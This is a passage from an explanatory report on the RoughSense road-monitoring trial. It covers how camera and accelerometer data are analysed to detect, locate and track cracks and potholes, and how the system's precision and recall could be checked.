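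RoughSense avoids some of these problems for now because it uses a single van with a fixed sensor, so the suspension and mounting are the same on every trip. Its readings could be useful for comparing one road with another, or one month with the next, even if its scale were wrong. With a fleet, engineers would have to calibrate each type of vehicle. Otherwise a road could seem to get worse because a van with stiffer suspension had driven over it.

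## How does AI recognise cracks and potholes in video?

A van needs a camera to find fine cracks early because they barely move its tyres. RMIT and RACV have not described the software that interprets RoughSense's video, but other teams have published their own methods in detail.

### From frame to report

Video is a series of still pictures, or frames, and most systems examine them one at a time. *YOLO26-RD* (Youwai, Chaipetch and colleagues, 2026) describes software for a company that surveys more than 10,000 km of road in Thailand. The company's camera sits on a rail above the vehicle's roof and points straight down. At 100 km/h, the software has to process about 21 frames a second for each frame to overlap half of the one before. *Autonomous defect logging* (Young) describes phones used as cameras behind the windscreens of Queensland inspectors' vehicles. A camera in that position films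 the road further ahead, but distant defects look small.

The software first shrinks the frame. Most of the Thai frames are 2,500 to 2,800 pixels wide, and the software reduces them to 640. At that size a typical crack is about one pixel wide or less, so shrinking can erase a faint one.

A neural network, which is a program with millions of adjustable numbers arranged in layers, then searches the picture. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones combine these into larger shapes. Engineers train the network on pictures in which people have marked the damage, rather than writing rules for what a crack looks like. The training software repeatedly compares the network's output with the marks and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The Thai team trained its network on 6,563 images. About a quarter showed no damage, which helps a network learn not to flag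 undamaged road.

For each possible defect, the network gives a type, a position and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance that the defect is real. Engineers choose a threshold, and the system reports only detections that score above it. This choice sets the balance between precision and recall.

The Thai system is designed to do all this in the vehicle and send only a record of about 150 bytes for each frame, compared with 661,000 bytes for the average picture.

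### Boxes and outlines

Some networks use object detection, which draws a rectangle around each defect. Others use semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel as undamaged or as a particular type of damage.

A box drawn around a pothole is often enough, since it gives the position and a rough size, but a box describes a crack poorly. If a crack 5 mm wide runs diagonally for 3 m, the smallest upright box around it is about 2.1 m on each side, and the crack fills only 0.3% of that area. The box does not show how wide the crack is, whether it branches, or how much sealant a crew would need. Marking the damaged pixels can show these details if the picture is sharp enough.

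Marking pixels takes people much longer than drawing boxes. Segment Anything, a program from Meta, can save some of that time by outlining the object inside a given box. *Pothole Risk Assessment with Geometrically Grounded Vision Language Models* (Aburaddaha, El Shair and colleagues, 2026) used it to outline 3,092 potholes in dashcam pictures without training it on roads.

### Scoring the overlap

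A predicted box or outline almost never matches the true one exactly, so researchers need a rule for what counts as correct. They usually use intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area inside both shapes ÷ area inside at least one of them

Suppose a pothole's true box measures 60 by 40 cm, and the network draws a box of the same size 15 cm too far to the right. The two boxes overlap in an area of 45 by 40 cm, or 1,800 cm². Together they cover 2,400 + 2,400 − 1,800 = 3,000 cm². The IoU is 1,800 ÷ 3,000, or 0.6. In many tests, a detection counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, so this one would pass.

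Small errors lower the IoU sharply when the shape is thin. If a crack and the predicted line are both 3 pixels wide but the line is one pixel to the side, they overlap for 2 pixels of a combined width of 4, and the IoU is 0.5. Boxes around cracks have a similar problem. Youwai and colleagues calculate that making a typical crack box 10 pixels too wide lowers the IoU to 0.77, while making it 10 pixels too long lowers it only to 0.97. The labeller largely chooses the width of the box, so some of the measured error comes from the labels, not the network.

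Aburaddaha and colleagues compared outlines from Segment Anything with outlines drawn by people and found an average IoU of 0.78. The program also estimates the IoU of its own outlines, and those estimates were 0.17 too high on average.

The usual summary score is average precision (AP), which doesn't depend on a single confidence threshold. The software ranks its detections from most to least confident and works out the precision at each correct one. Suppose a road has four potholes and the system makes five detections, which in order are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision is 100% at the first and second potholes it finds, and 75% at the third, since three of the first four detections are right. It never finds the fourth pothole, which counts as zero. The AP is the average of these four values, (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) ÷ 4, or about 0.69.

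Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of this score over all damage types. For "mAP50", a detection needs an IoU of at least 0.5 to count. The stricter "mAP50-95" averages the results for IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

### The labelled pictures

| Dataset | Images | Place | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDD2022 | 47,420 | Six countries | Boxes, 4 damage types |
| PaveSync | 52,747 | Seven countries | Boxes, 13 damage types |
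| GAPs | 1,969 | Germany | Boxes, including cracks, potholes and patches |
| EdmCrack1000 | 1,000 | Canada | Pixels, cracks only |
| M2S-RoAD | 1,071 | New South Wales | Pixels, 9 types of damage or road feature |

The RDD2022 images come from Japan, India, the Czech Republic, Norway, the United States and China. *RDD2022* (Arya, Maeda and colleagues, 2022) explains that most of the cameras were phones in cars, but the set also includes Google Street View pictures and images from motorbikes, drones and a Norwegian survey vehicle. Labellers drew a box around each defect they recognised and marked it as a lengthwise crack, a crosswise crack, crocodile cracking or a pothole. The organisers released more than 55,000 of these labels and kept the rest secret. Competitors sent their predictions to a server, which scored them against the hidden labels (*Crowdsensing-based Road Damage Detection Challenge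 (CRDDC-2022)*, 2022).

*PaveSync* (Asamoah, Agyei Kyem and Danyo, 2025) merged existing public datasets under one set of damage names. Shared names matter because the same label can mean different things across datasets. In the first Japanese version of RDD, a single category covered potholes, ruts, bumps and places where the surface had separated.

Labels also contain mistakes. In Thailand, one engineer drew the boxes and a second checked every frame. The team later reviewed 113 high-confidence detections that had been counted as false alarms and found that most were real damage missing from the labels. The network's precision was therefore higher than measured.

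### The Sydney data

*M2S-RoAD* (Tseng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest of these datasets to Victorian conditions. The University of Sydney team drove around Cudal, Katoomba, Lithgow and Bathurst in New South Wales in a car fitted with a forward-facing camera and a lidar, a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses. They traced the damage in 1,071 camera images by hand, then used the known positions of the two sensors to transfer the outlines to the laser measurements.

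The team tested five networks, using only the camera images. The best averaged an IoU of 68% across the nine types of damage, and the worst 39%. Scores differed far more between types of damage than between networks. On average, the networks scored 92% for cracks but only about 30% for ruts and for potholes without water. Tseng and colleagues attribute the gap between cracks and ruts to the fact that cracks made up two-thirds of the labelled pixels and ruts less than 1%.

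The 92% warrants some caution. Thin lines rarely overlap that well, so the labellers probably traced whole cracked areas rather than each crack. Three of the networks scored 100% for manholes in sunny weather. A perfect match with a hand-drawn outline is unlikely on a new picture, so some test frames may have been very similar to training frames from the same video.

### Results under other conditions

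In *An Enhanced YOLOv8 Model for Real-Time and Accurate Pothole Detection and Measurement*, Yurdakul and Taşdemir (2025) report 93.7% precision and 90.4% recall for potholes. They took their pictures on foot and tested the model on 156 images from the same collection as the training images. Detecting potholes from a van at 60 km/h would be harder.

The Thai survey is more realistic because its pictures came from ordinary commercial work. On 551 images not used to train or choose the model, one of the larger versions had a precision of 82%, a recall of 67% and an mAP50 of 0.74, so it missed about a third of the labelled damage. The same version had scored 0.81 on the images that the team used to select it, which shows that scores from images used during development can overstate performance. The test also used the company's own roads and camera.

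A network can perform much worse on roads it was not trained on. For *Robust Pothole Detection through dual-pass RGB and Depth Fusion* (2025), Lam, Chen and colleagues filmed two streets in Cambridge, England, from a bicycle and trained one network on each. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are. The network trained on Tennis Court Road scored 0.77 for potholes there but 0.05 on West Road, a fall of 94%. The network trained on West Road scored 0.34 there and 0.09 on Tennis Court Road, a fall of 73%. Scores on motorway pictures were close to zero.

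The datasets were small, and the Tennis Court Road test had only 27 potholes. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that in practice a developer would train one network on all its pictures. But networks trained on larger datasets have the same weakness. Those trained on an earlier, Japan-only version of RDD did much worse in India and the Czech Republic, although Arya and colleagues report that adding pictures from other countries helped.

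The images in RDD2022 show almost entirely asphalt roads, while most of Victoria's main roads have a sprayed seal. A network trained only on RDD2022 would therefore need a separate test on sprayed seals before a council could trust it.

### What fools a camera

Shadows are a common problem. In the Thai pictures, a crack differs from sound road by only a few shades of grey, and tree shade can create a stronger contrast than the crack. Brightening the whole picture to reveal a crack in the shade can wash out one in the sun. Youwai and colleagues therefore added a step that corrects each part of the picture separately. When they added only this step to a standard network, however, the improvement did not carry over to new images.

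Sealed cracks look much like open ones because both are dark, narrow lines. Some datasets label sealed cracks separately so that a network can learn the difference, but RDD2022 does not. *ResiliFlow* (2026) notes that manholes can look like potholes. A network that recognises a crack in a close-up may also miss several small defects in a wide view.

Rain changes how the whole road looks. The Sydney networks averaged about 97% for cracks in cloudy weather but 39% in the rain, when reflections and drops on the lens spoiled some pictures. In the rain they did better on water-filled potholes, scoring 85%, because the team had labelled these as a separate type and many appeared in the rainy pictures. However, water hides a pothole's depth. In Cambridge, the two networks scored 0.15 and 0.03 on a set of potholes with standing water, fallen leaves or heavy shade.

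There is less evidence for night driving. M2S-RoAD groups its pictures into sunny, cloudy, overcast and rainy, with no group for night. In poor light a camera needs a longer exposure, which causes blur. At 60 km/h a van moves 1.7 cm in a thousandth of a second. If the camera points straight down, this movement would smear a 5 mm crack running across the road but leave one running along the road fairly sharp.

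### Why depth is harder than width

Road managers need to know the depth of a pothole as well as its width. *What! I don't have to change my RMP* (Sterling, 2025), a conference abstract from a company that sells defect detection, notes that most Victorian councils base their repair rules on a defect's dimensions. One example rule requires action when a pothole is at least 300 mm across and 50 mm deep.

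Width is fairly simple if the software knows the camera's height and angle and the road is roughly flat. Each row of pixels then corresponds to a known distance ahead:

width = width in pixels × distance ÷ focal length in pixels

If the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, a hole that appears 50 pixels wide from 6 m away is 50 × 6 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3 m wide.

Depth has no such formula, because a pixel records only the direction the light came from. From a camera 1.5 m above the road, one line of sight meets the flat surface 6 m ahead. If there were a hole there, the same line would continue to a point 5 cm below the surface, 6.2 m ahead. Both points appear in the same pixel, so a dark patch of flat road and the floor of a hole can look alike. If the hole is 30 cm long and more than about 7.5 cm deep, its near edge hides the floor completely.

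Software can guess depth from shading and context, but the guesses are poor for potholes. Aburaddaha and colleagues tried general-purpose depth programs, which failed to show the hollows at all. Their own system uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether a pothole looks shallow, medium or deep. Its answers scored only 0.10 for agreement with measured depths, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, although it tended to rank the potholes in the right order.

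Rough depth estimates can still help find potholes. When Lam and colleagues combined them with the ordinary detections, the Tennis Court Road network's score on the difficult pictures rose from 0.03 to 0.17. But on Tennis Court Road itself, where the network already worked well, the score fell from 0.77 to 0.60.

Several frames give the software real evidence of depth. Suppose the van in the example moves 2 m closer, and the camera points horizontally. The point on the flat road is now 4 m away and appears 375 pixels below the centre of the picture. The point on the floor of the hole is 4.2 m away and appears 369 pixels below the centre. If the picture is sharp and the distance the van has moved is known, the software can detect the hole from this 6-pixel difference. Bouncing also shifts the picture, but it shifts the hole and the surrounding road together, so the software can still compare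 them.

A stereo camera takes two pictures at once from slightly different positions, so the van's movement doesn't matter. But with lenses 12 cm apart, the same two points 6 m ahead would differ by only about two-thirds of a pixel, and stereo works better at close range.

Yurdakul and Taşdemir used a depth camera, which records a distance for every pixel. They subtracted the distance to the surrounding road from the distance to the bottom of the hole. If the road is 1.20 m from the camera and the bottom of the hole is 1.25 m away, the hole is 5 cm deep. Measuring from the surrounding road also corrects for the camera moving up and down with the vehicle's suspension. In *Civil Engineering* magazine in 2026, Sukel described PaveX, an American start-up whose sensors map depth in millimetres. Its founder said that its road-condition scores in one pilot were within 5 points of a human inspector's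 on a 100-point scale.

Lidar measures distance directly and doesn't need daylight, but its measurements can be sparse. The Sydney scanner has 128 beams spread over 45 degrees. If the beams are evenly spaced, neighbouring ones hit a flat road about 35 cm apart at a distance of 10 m, which is wide enough to miss a pothole. For each picture, the team therefore combined 41 scans taken from the moving vehicle over about four seconds around the time of the picture. Reflections from water still distort both the laser readings and the picture.

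### RoughSense's camera

RACV's release on Eco News does not say whether the software draws boxes or marks pixels, what confidence threshold it uses, or which pictures the engineers trained it on. It doesn't mention lidar or a stereo camera. If RoughSense uses a single ordinary camera, it could still estimate depth from several frames, since it also records the van's movement. RMIT has not said whether it does this.

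RACV's claim about ruts is the hardest to explain from published work. RDD2022 has no label for ruts, and the Sydney networks recognised them poorly. To identify them reliably, RoughSense would probably need its own labelled pictures or some measurement of the road's shape. Mark Orlando's flags could help the engineers find suitable frames, but a flag marks only a place, so someone would still have to draw the box or outline around each rut.

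Detecting damage before a crack opens would require a different technique. In *Vision-Based Multi-perspective Road Pre-damage Detection*, Vlachakis, d’Avigneau and colleagues (2025) compared images of a material sample to measure how far its surface had stretched or shifted, which can be an early sign of failure. After they corrected for the camera's angle, their strain measurements were within 19% of those from a camera facing the sample head-on. They propose using cameras on everyday cars, where the software would also have to handle blur, changing light and dirt on the road.

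## How are the signals combined, and how is one defect followed over time?

Sensor fusion combines camera images with accelerometer readings. The camera can record a crack that barely moves the wheels, and the accelerometer works in the dark. RACV's release on Eco News does not explain how RoughSense combines them, but other teams have described the steps such a system needs.

### Lining up the video and the jolts

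The sensors take readings at different rates, and their clocks may disagree. *Road Surface Condition Evaluation Using Imaging, LiDAR, and Multi-Grade Navigation Systems* (Eissa, Hodaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of Indiana roads using a camera that recorded 30 frames a second and a motion sensor that could take 100 readings a second. The team used time tags stored in the video to match each frame to the vehicle's position. A van at 60 km/h moves 1.7 m in a tenth of a second, so a clock error of that size could link a jolt to the wrong patch of road.

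Even with perfect clocks, the two signals from one pothole come at different times. If the camera detects a hole 10 m ahead of the front wheels, the jolt follows 0.6 seconds later at 60 km/h and 1.2 seconds later at 30 km/h. Because the delay depends on speed, the software has to track how far the van has moved since the frame and look for a jolt when the front wheels should reach the hole.

A system can also detect a jolt first and then retrieve the video from just before it. *BS Dataset* (Benedetti and Bortolotto, 2026) describes a dataset owned by the tyre maker Bridgestone. The researchers put a phone on the windscreen of a Volkswagen Golf and recorded video continuously. When the phone's acceleration passed a threshold, an app saved the footage from before the impact, along with the car's speed and location. The researchers then had to remove recordings triggered by braking, cornering,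 manholes and speed bumps. Of their 17,553 road images, 5,250 had valid impact readings.

This approach avoids storing hours of video of undamaged road, but it saves no footage of a hole if the driver steers around it. It would also miss most fine cracks. Benedetti and Bortolotto left the next step, combining images and vibration in one detector, to future work.

### Early and late fusion

Engineers can combine the evidence at several stages. *Review of Uneven Road Surface Information Perception Methods for Suspension Preview Control* lists three kinds of input: raw data, features and results.

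In early fusion, one neural network receives the raw video and vibration data together. It can learn patterns that appear only when the two are combined, but it needs many examples in which they are closely aligned. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and a rule combines the detectors' results. Engineers can then replace the camera's software without retraining the accelerometer's, but any detail missing from those results is lost. Middle fusion reduces each sensor's data to a set of features, such as edges or vibration patterns, and combines those.

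Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared all three in *A Multi-modal Fusion Network for Terrain Perception Based on Illumination Aware*. They fitted a car with a windscreen camera and an accelerometer on the front right suspension, then drove on asphalt, gravel and concrete at noon, dusk and night. They converted each second of vibration into an image showing the strength of different frequencies over time, so that the network received both signals in the same format.

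Across nine combinations of light and speed, early fusion identified the road type correctly 85% of the time on average, and middle and late fusion both averaged 88%. The team's own network averaged 91%. It estimated the light level from the picture and was designed to rely more on the accelerometer as the light faded.

The team's network beat the single-sensor methods in only five of the nine conditions. A version without the light estimate beat it in two of the three night conditions, where the estimate should have helped most. Most of the scores are multiples of 1/64 or 1/128, which suggests the tests were so small that one more correct answer adds about a percentage point. The tests also involved telling gravel from asphalt at 10 to 30 km/h, which is a different task from finding a pothole.

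### Late fusion with numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 1% of the short stretches of road a van crosses have a defect. The video detector flags 60% of the stretches with a defect and 3% of those without, so a flag is 20 times as likely on a stretch with a defect. The accelerometer records a jolt on 45% of the stretches with a defect and 3% of those without, so a jolt is 15 times as likely on a stretch with a defect.

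Bayes' rule combines the two using odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after both signals = odds before × 20 × 15

The odds before either signal are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 300 gives 300 to 99, a probability of 300 ÷ 399, or about 75%. The video flag alone would give 17%, and the jolt alone 13%.

A missing jolt is also evidence, but only if a tyre crossed the suspected defect. If one did, the probability that a defect flagged on video is real falls from 17% to about 10%. If the defect passed between the wheels, the probability stays at 17%. The software therefore needs the defect's position in the lane as well as its distance ahead.

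The 75% figure is correct only if the two detectors make their mistakes independently. In 10,000 stretches of road there would be 100 defects, and both signals would appear at 27 of them. With independent mistakes, both signals would also appear at about 9 of the 9,900 undamaged stretches. Defects would therefore account for 27 of the roughly 36 stretches with both signals, or 75%.

Now suppose 99 of the sound stretches have a manhole cover that looks like a pothole and also jolts the van. Each detector still raises a false alarm on 3% of sound stretches, but the false alarms now coincide on about 103 of them. Only 27 of the 130 double detections, or about 21%, are real. Multiplying the detectors' separate figures would miss this overlap, so engineers can instead check a sample of double detections on the road and use the share that turn out to be real.

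The independence problem is worse when both detectors use the same sensor. Lam and colleagues combined an ordinary pothole detector with a depth estimate from the same picture, so a shadow could mislead both. On pictures with water, leaves or heavy shade, fusion raised the average precision of their West Road network from 0.09 to 0.17, but recall fell from 0.36 to 0.25. A stricter confidence threshold in the fused version may explain part of the drop in recall. The team also weighted each detector by its score on the test pictures, and an operator would not have those scores for a new road.

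Eissa and colleagues compared a camera and an accelerometer without combining their signals, but their results can be used to estimate how simple combinations would have performed. On 8 km of road with 130 known irregularities, the camera software missed 15 and raised 15 false alarms. The better of two accelerometer methods missed 7 and raised no false alarms. A system that accepted a report from either sensor would have missed at most 7 irregularities and raised 15 false alarms. A system that required both sensors to agree would have raised no false alarms but missed between 15 and 22 irregularities.

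These results somewhat favour the accelerometer, because the team counted joints and bumps as irregularities and used a camera network that was trained on photographs of cracks from a university campus and not retrained for the survey.

### Where was the defect?

To follow a defect over time, the system has to recognise it on the next pass, and satellite positions are often too rough for this on their own. Badibanga Kalenda, Bonnifait and Mittet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping*, treat errors of a few metres as typical of the sensors in cars. However, a low-cost satellite and motion unit in the Indiana survey was accurate to between 2 and 5 cm after later processing.

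The defect's position also differs from the van's. If the camera detects a hole 10 m ahead, the software has to add that distance to the van's position in the direction of travel. At 60 km/h, the van moves almost 17 m between readings if its receiver updates once a second, so the software also has to estimate where the van was between readings.

Many systems then move each position onto the nearest suitable road on a digital map, a step called map matching. If a position is 4 m to the side of the road and 3 m too far along it, map matching removes only the 4 m error. It can also choose the wrong road near a junction or beside a service road, so good software checks the direction of travel and the van's earlier positions. Matching to an ordinary road map doesn't identify which lane the van was in.

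A parked vehicle causes a further problem because its recorded position drifts, leaving a cluster of points. *Improving Fuzzy-Logic based Map-Matching Method with Trajectory Stay-Point Detection* (2022) proposes finding these clusters and removing the redundant points before matching the route to a map. This could be useful for a patrol van, which stops at every breakdown.

### Turning detections into defect sites

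The next step is to group detections that probably come from the same defect. A common method, DBSCAN, links detections within a chosen radius of each other into a group. The engineers set how many detections must be close together to confirm the group.

Suppose a road has two potholes, 100 m and 108 m from its start, and a van detects each of them on three passes. Because of positioning errors, the six detections appear at 97, 100, 102, 106, 108 and 111 m. If even a single detection can count as a site, the total depends entirely on the radius:

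| Radius | Groups, by distance along the road | Defect sites |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 97; 100 and 102; 106 and 108; 111 | 4 |
| 3 m | 97, 100 and 102; 106, 108 and 111 | 2 |
| 5 m | All six together | 1 |

A radius that is too small counts one pothole as several, each with too few readings to show growth. If the radius is too large, two nearby potholes are recorded as one site and their readings are mixed. That site would seem to have worsened if the first pass recorded the shallower hole and the next pass the deeper one.

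The best radius depends on the object and the positioning error. *On the mapping of Points of Interest through StreetView imagery* (2019) used 10 m for objects that people had marked in street pictures, and suggested a larger radius for buildings than for trees. Requiring more detections reduces false alarms but also reduces coverage, as with MIT's taxis.

The average position of a group of detections is usually more accurate than the position of a single detection. *Map++* (2015), a system that finds road features with phones, gives more weight to positions with lower expected error. It creates a new feature when a detection doesn't fit an existing group.

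Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues tested grouping with a 4 m radius in a simulation of 33 traffic signs along 1.2 km of road. The simulated cameras missed about 10% of signs. With 50 vehicles, sorting the detections by type of sign before grouping them raised F1, the combined measure of precision and recall, from 71% to 91%. Without this step, the software merged different signs on the same pole.

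In a separate set of runs, F1 rose from about 0.75 with five vehicles to 0.95 with more than 25, then levelled off. These figures don't show how many passes a road survey needs, because potholes are harder to recognise than signs and they change shape. The simulation also used many vehicles, each with its own fixed error, so adding vehicles helped to cancel these errors out. Repeated passes by one van average out random errors, but they don't remove a fixed error, such as one caused by a camera that points slightly too high.

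Sorting by type first could cause problems because a crack may turn into a pothole. The software would then close the crack's record and open a new one for the pothole, just when the change mattered most. A tracking system needs to let a defect change type without merging separate defects.

### Telling growth from noise

Two measurements of an unchanged pothole will rarely be identical. Suppose the error in one severity reading has a standard deviation of s, a measure of its typical size. If the errors are independent, the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of √2 × s, or about 1.4s. For roughly bell-shaped errors, 95% of such differences fall within 1.96 standard deviations of zero:

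smallest clear change = 1.96 × √2 × s ≈ 2.8s

If s is 5 mm for a depth reading, two readings must differ by about 14 mm before the change is statistically significant at the 95% level. An increase from 30 to 38 mm could easily be measurement noise.

Averaging several passes lowers this limit. With n passes in each period, it becomes 2.8s ÷ √n, so four passes in August and four in October would reduce it from 14 mm to 7 mm. Engineers can also fit a line through all the readings. With one reading a week for nine weeks and the same 5 mm error, they can detect a steady trend of more than about 1.3 mm a week, or 10 mm over the period.

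Checking many sites at once produces some false signs of change. If none of 300 sites had changed, the 95% test would still flag about 15 by chance, about half of them as having worsened. To reduce these errors, engineers can require a larger change or wait for later passes to confirm it.

Research on road roughness gives some idea of how large the errors are. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Road Maintenance Interventions on IRI Value*, which uses data from ordinary connected cars, cites an earlier comparison by Mahlberg in which such data had an R² of 0.79 with measurements from specialist survey vehicles. The remaining scatter therefore had a standard deviation about 46% as large as that of the survey readings. That is accurate enough to separate rough roads from smooth ones, but it does not show that the cars could measure a small change at one site.

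### Changes that are not growth

Averaging removes only random errors. If every August pass was dry and every October pass wet, more passes would not remove the difference caused by the weather.

- Speed changes the jolt from the same hole. *Anomaly Detection in Driving by Cluster Analysis Twice* (2022) deals with this by correcting the readings for speed, grouping them by speed, and only then looking for unusual ones.
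- Lane position determines which part of the hole a tyre hits. A shift of 20 cm can turn a sharp jolt into a slight one, or into none.
- Light changes a pothole's appearance. Tseng and colleagues note that its depth looks very different in sunshine and under cloud.
- Rain fills the hole, and software that treats a water-filled pothole as a separate type might record it as a new defect.
- Repairs reset the history. Averaging readings from before and after a patch would describe a pothole that never existed.

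It can be hard to tell a repair from a missed detection. If a system detects a pothole on 70% of passes, it will miss that pothole three times in a row about 3% of the time. Repair records from the road manager would show whether the pothole was repaired, and a clear picture of the patch might too.

To measure change between surveys, engineers would also have to keep the severity scale from the first one. One of the accelerometer methods that Eissa and colleagues tested labels the strongest 10% of detected irregularities as severe. This works for ranking sites within one survey, but the share labelled severe would still be 10% if every road got worse. Their other method recalculates its threshold for each dataset, so rougher roads would raise it.

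### Tracking and prediction

RMIT reports that repeat passes identified worsening potholes. This is a claim about tracking, which records what has already happened to a defect. Predicting what will happen to it next is a separate task, and only later observations can show whether a prediction was right.

A defect's tracked history can help predict its growth, but small errors grow quickly when a trend is extended. In the example with nine weekly readings, the growth rate is uncertain by about ±1.3 mm a week. That alone makes the predicted depth 12 weeks after the last reading uncertain by about ±20 mm, which is a large margin if a road manager must act at 50 mm. The calculation also assumes steady growth, and not every pothole grows steadily.

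A better forecast might include rainfall, traffic and the type of pavement. In New South Wales, the $2.9 million Asset AI trial put 32 sensors on public buses. According to Infrastructure Magazine's *AI and predictive analysis to streamline road maintenance*, the technology could be combined with local weather observations to predict how fast roads deteriorate. This is a possible use, not a test result.

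To test predictions fairly, engineers would record a forecast for each site, then measure the site later without changing the forecast. They would also compare the forecasts with a simple alternative, such as assuming that every pothole grows at the average rate. For early damage, the test would have to include cracks that never became potholes as well as those that did. Otherwise, a system that predicted a pothole at every crack would always seem right.

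## How accurate are the detections, and what do 300 defects show?

RMIT and RACV have published totals for the trial's first two months but no error rates. The totals show roughly how much RoughSense reported but very little about how often it was right.

### Reading the totals

Flinos gives a rate of one distinct site for every 3.7 km, which implies about 270 sites, slightly fewer than RACV's "more than 300" defects. Repeat detections could also explain the gap. If the system recorded 270 sites and detected 30 of them again, its log would have 300 entries.

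The "thousand kilometres" in Eco News is most likely the distance driven rather than the length of different roads covered. A van that repeats its routes would have to drive much further than 1,000 km to cover that length of different roads. If it drove 3,000 km, the rate of one site per 3.7 km would give about 810 sites, which RACV would be unlikely to describe as "more than 300".

In that case, one site per 3.7 km does not describe the condition of the roads, because the figure depends on how often the van drives the same roads. In an invented example, a van repeatedly drives the same 100 km of road, which has 300 real defects. The system finds half of them on any one pass, and each pass adds five false alarms in new places.

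| Passes | Distance driven | Real sites found | False sites | Driving per site | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 km | 150 | 5 | 0.6 km | 97% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 km | 225 | 10 | 0.9 km | 96% | 75% |
| 10 | 1,000 km | 300 | 50 | 2.9 km | 86% | 100% |

By the tenth pass, defects seem far rarer even though the road hasn't changed. The trial's rate could likewise fall by January even if the peninsula's roads get worse. Recall rises because each pass is another chance to find a defect, and precision falls because false alarms accumulate. Real systems would gain less recall than this, since a crack too faint for the camera on one pass is often too faint on the next.

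Repeated passes also complicate comparisons between roads. Suppose two 10 km roads each have 20 defects, and the system finds 30% of them on each pass. It would find about 19 defects on a road it passed ten times and 6 on a road it passed once. More passes could explain the high total on the Frankston-Flinders Road corridor.

The total is also compatible with very different precision and recall. If 285 of the 300 reports were real defects and the roads had 300 defects in all, precision and recall would both be 95%. If only 150 were real and the roads had 1,000 defects, precision would be 50% and recall 15%.

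The total also doesn't show whether the system detected defects early. To show that, the engineers would have to publish the type and size of each defect on the day the system first recorded it. The total counts a wide pothole first recorded at 20 mm deep the same as one first recorded at 60 mm, although only the first was caught early under Sterling's example repair rule, which has a depth limit of 50 mm.

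### What the driver's flags can confirm

RACV has described only one check on the detections, which is Mark Orlando's flags. They can confirm potholes better than fine cracks. A detection without a flag may be a false alarm or a defect that Orlando missed.

*PAS 2161* (Muller, Brittain and colleagues, 2026) describes trials in which British researchers had 19 council engineers rate the condition of roads on a tablet from a moving car. To get reliable ratings, the researchers had someone else drive, put no more than two engineers in a car, and let them take a break every half hour. They still discarded five engineers' datasets, which were outliers or agreed poorly with the rest, and found that a representative rating took at least five or six engineers. Rating a road's overall condition leaves more room for opinion than spotting a hole does, but Orlando has to spot holes alone while driving.

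Flags can also record defects that the AI can't identify. *Challenges and Opportunities of Using Computer Vision AI for Routine Maintenance Management* (Yang and Pradhan, 2025) describes a system at the contractor Downer whose AI can't identify every type of defect that maintenance planners need. Inspectors fill the gaps by clicking a button as they drive, which records the location and a picture. Those clicks make the final list more complete, but because they are part of the product, they can't also be used to test it. Orlando's flags may fill gaps in this way as well as help validate detections.

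### Checking a sample of sites

Precision is fairly easy to measure. An inspector visits a random sample of the reported sites soon after the van has passed and counts how many have a real defect.

Suppose the inspector visits 50 sites and finds a real defect at 45. (These figures are invented too.) The estimated precision is 90%, but another 50 sites would probably give a slightly different answer. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of precisions that fit the result:

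(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share found to be real, n is the number of sites visited, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.9 and n = 50, the range is about 79% to 96%. Visiting 100 sites and finding 90 real would narrow it to between 83% and 94%.

The sample has to be random. If the inspector went only to sites that Orlando had also flagged, or to those with the clearest video, the result would be too high. A single figure for all defects can also be high despite poor performance on the less common types. If only five of the 50 sites had been flagged as cracks and four were real, the interval for cracks would run from 38% to 96%, which is too wide to be much use. Early warning depends largely on cracks, so the inspector would do better to draw a separate sample for each type.

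### Estimating what the system missed

Recall is harder to measure because it depends on defects that may not be on any list. Capture-recapture estimates how many were missed by comparing two incomplete lists. Biologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and checking what share of a later catch is marked.

Suppose the system finds 270 sites, the driver flags 100, and 60 sites are on both lists. The system found 60 of the driver's 100, so if those 100 are typical of all real defects, its recall is 60%. Its 270 sites would then be 60% of the total:

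real sites = 270 × 100 ÷ 60 = 450

Together the two lists contain 310 different sites, so about 140 would be on neither.

This calculation assumes every reported site is real. If the system's precision were 90%, only 243 of its sites would be real and the estimated total would drop to 405. Recall would stay at 60%, because it depends only on how many of the driver's sites the system found. With 100 sites flagged by the driver, the 95% interval for recall is about 50% to 69%. If poor positioning made 10 of the 60 shared sites look like different places, the estimated recall would fall to 50%.

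The bigger problem is that the driver's 100 sites are unlikely to be typical. A large pothole is easy for both the driver and the system to notice, and a fine crack is hard for both. The next table splits the same totals by size, again with invented figures:

| | Large potholes | Small or early defects | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real sites | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| System finds | 70 | 200 | 270 |
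| Driver flags | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| On both lists | 56 | 4 | 60 |
| True recall | 70% | 20% | 25% |

The last column has the same 270, 100 and 60 as before, so the simple calculation still gives a recall of 60%, but the true recall is 25%. The estimate is too high because most of the driver's flags are on large potholes, which the system is good at finding, and few are on the small defects that make up most of the total.

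Engineers can reduce this error by calculating the total separately for each defect size. In this example, that gives the correct totals of 100 (70 × 80 ÷ 56) and 1,000 (200 × 20 ÷ 4). But the second total depends on only four shared sites, and if there had been two by chance, the estimate would have been 2,000. Whatever formula engineers use, they can't get a good estimate of how many fine cracks the system misses from a driver who rarely notices them.

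The result would be worse still if the driver saw the system's alerts first. If the alerts prompted the driver to flag 50 more of the system's sites, the driver would have 150 flags, 110 of them shared with the system. The estimated recall would rise from 60% to 73% even though the system had found nothing new.

### How road agencies validate survey equipment

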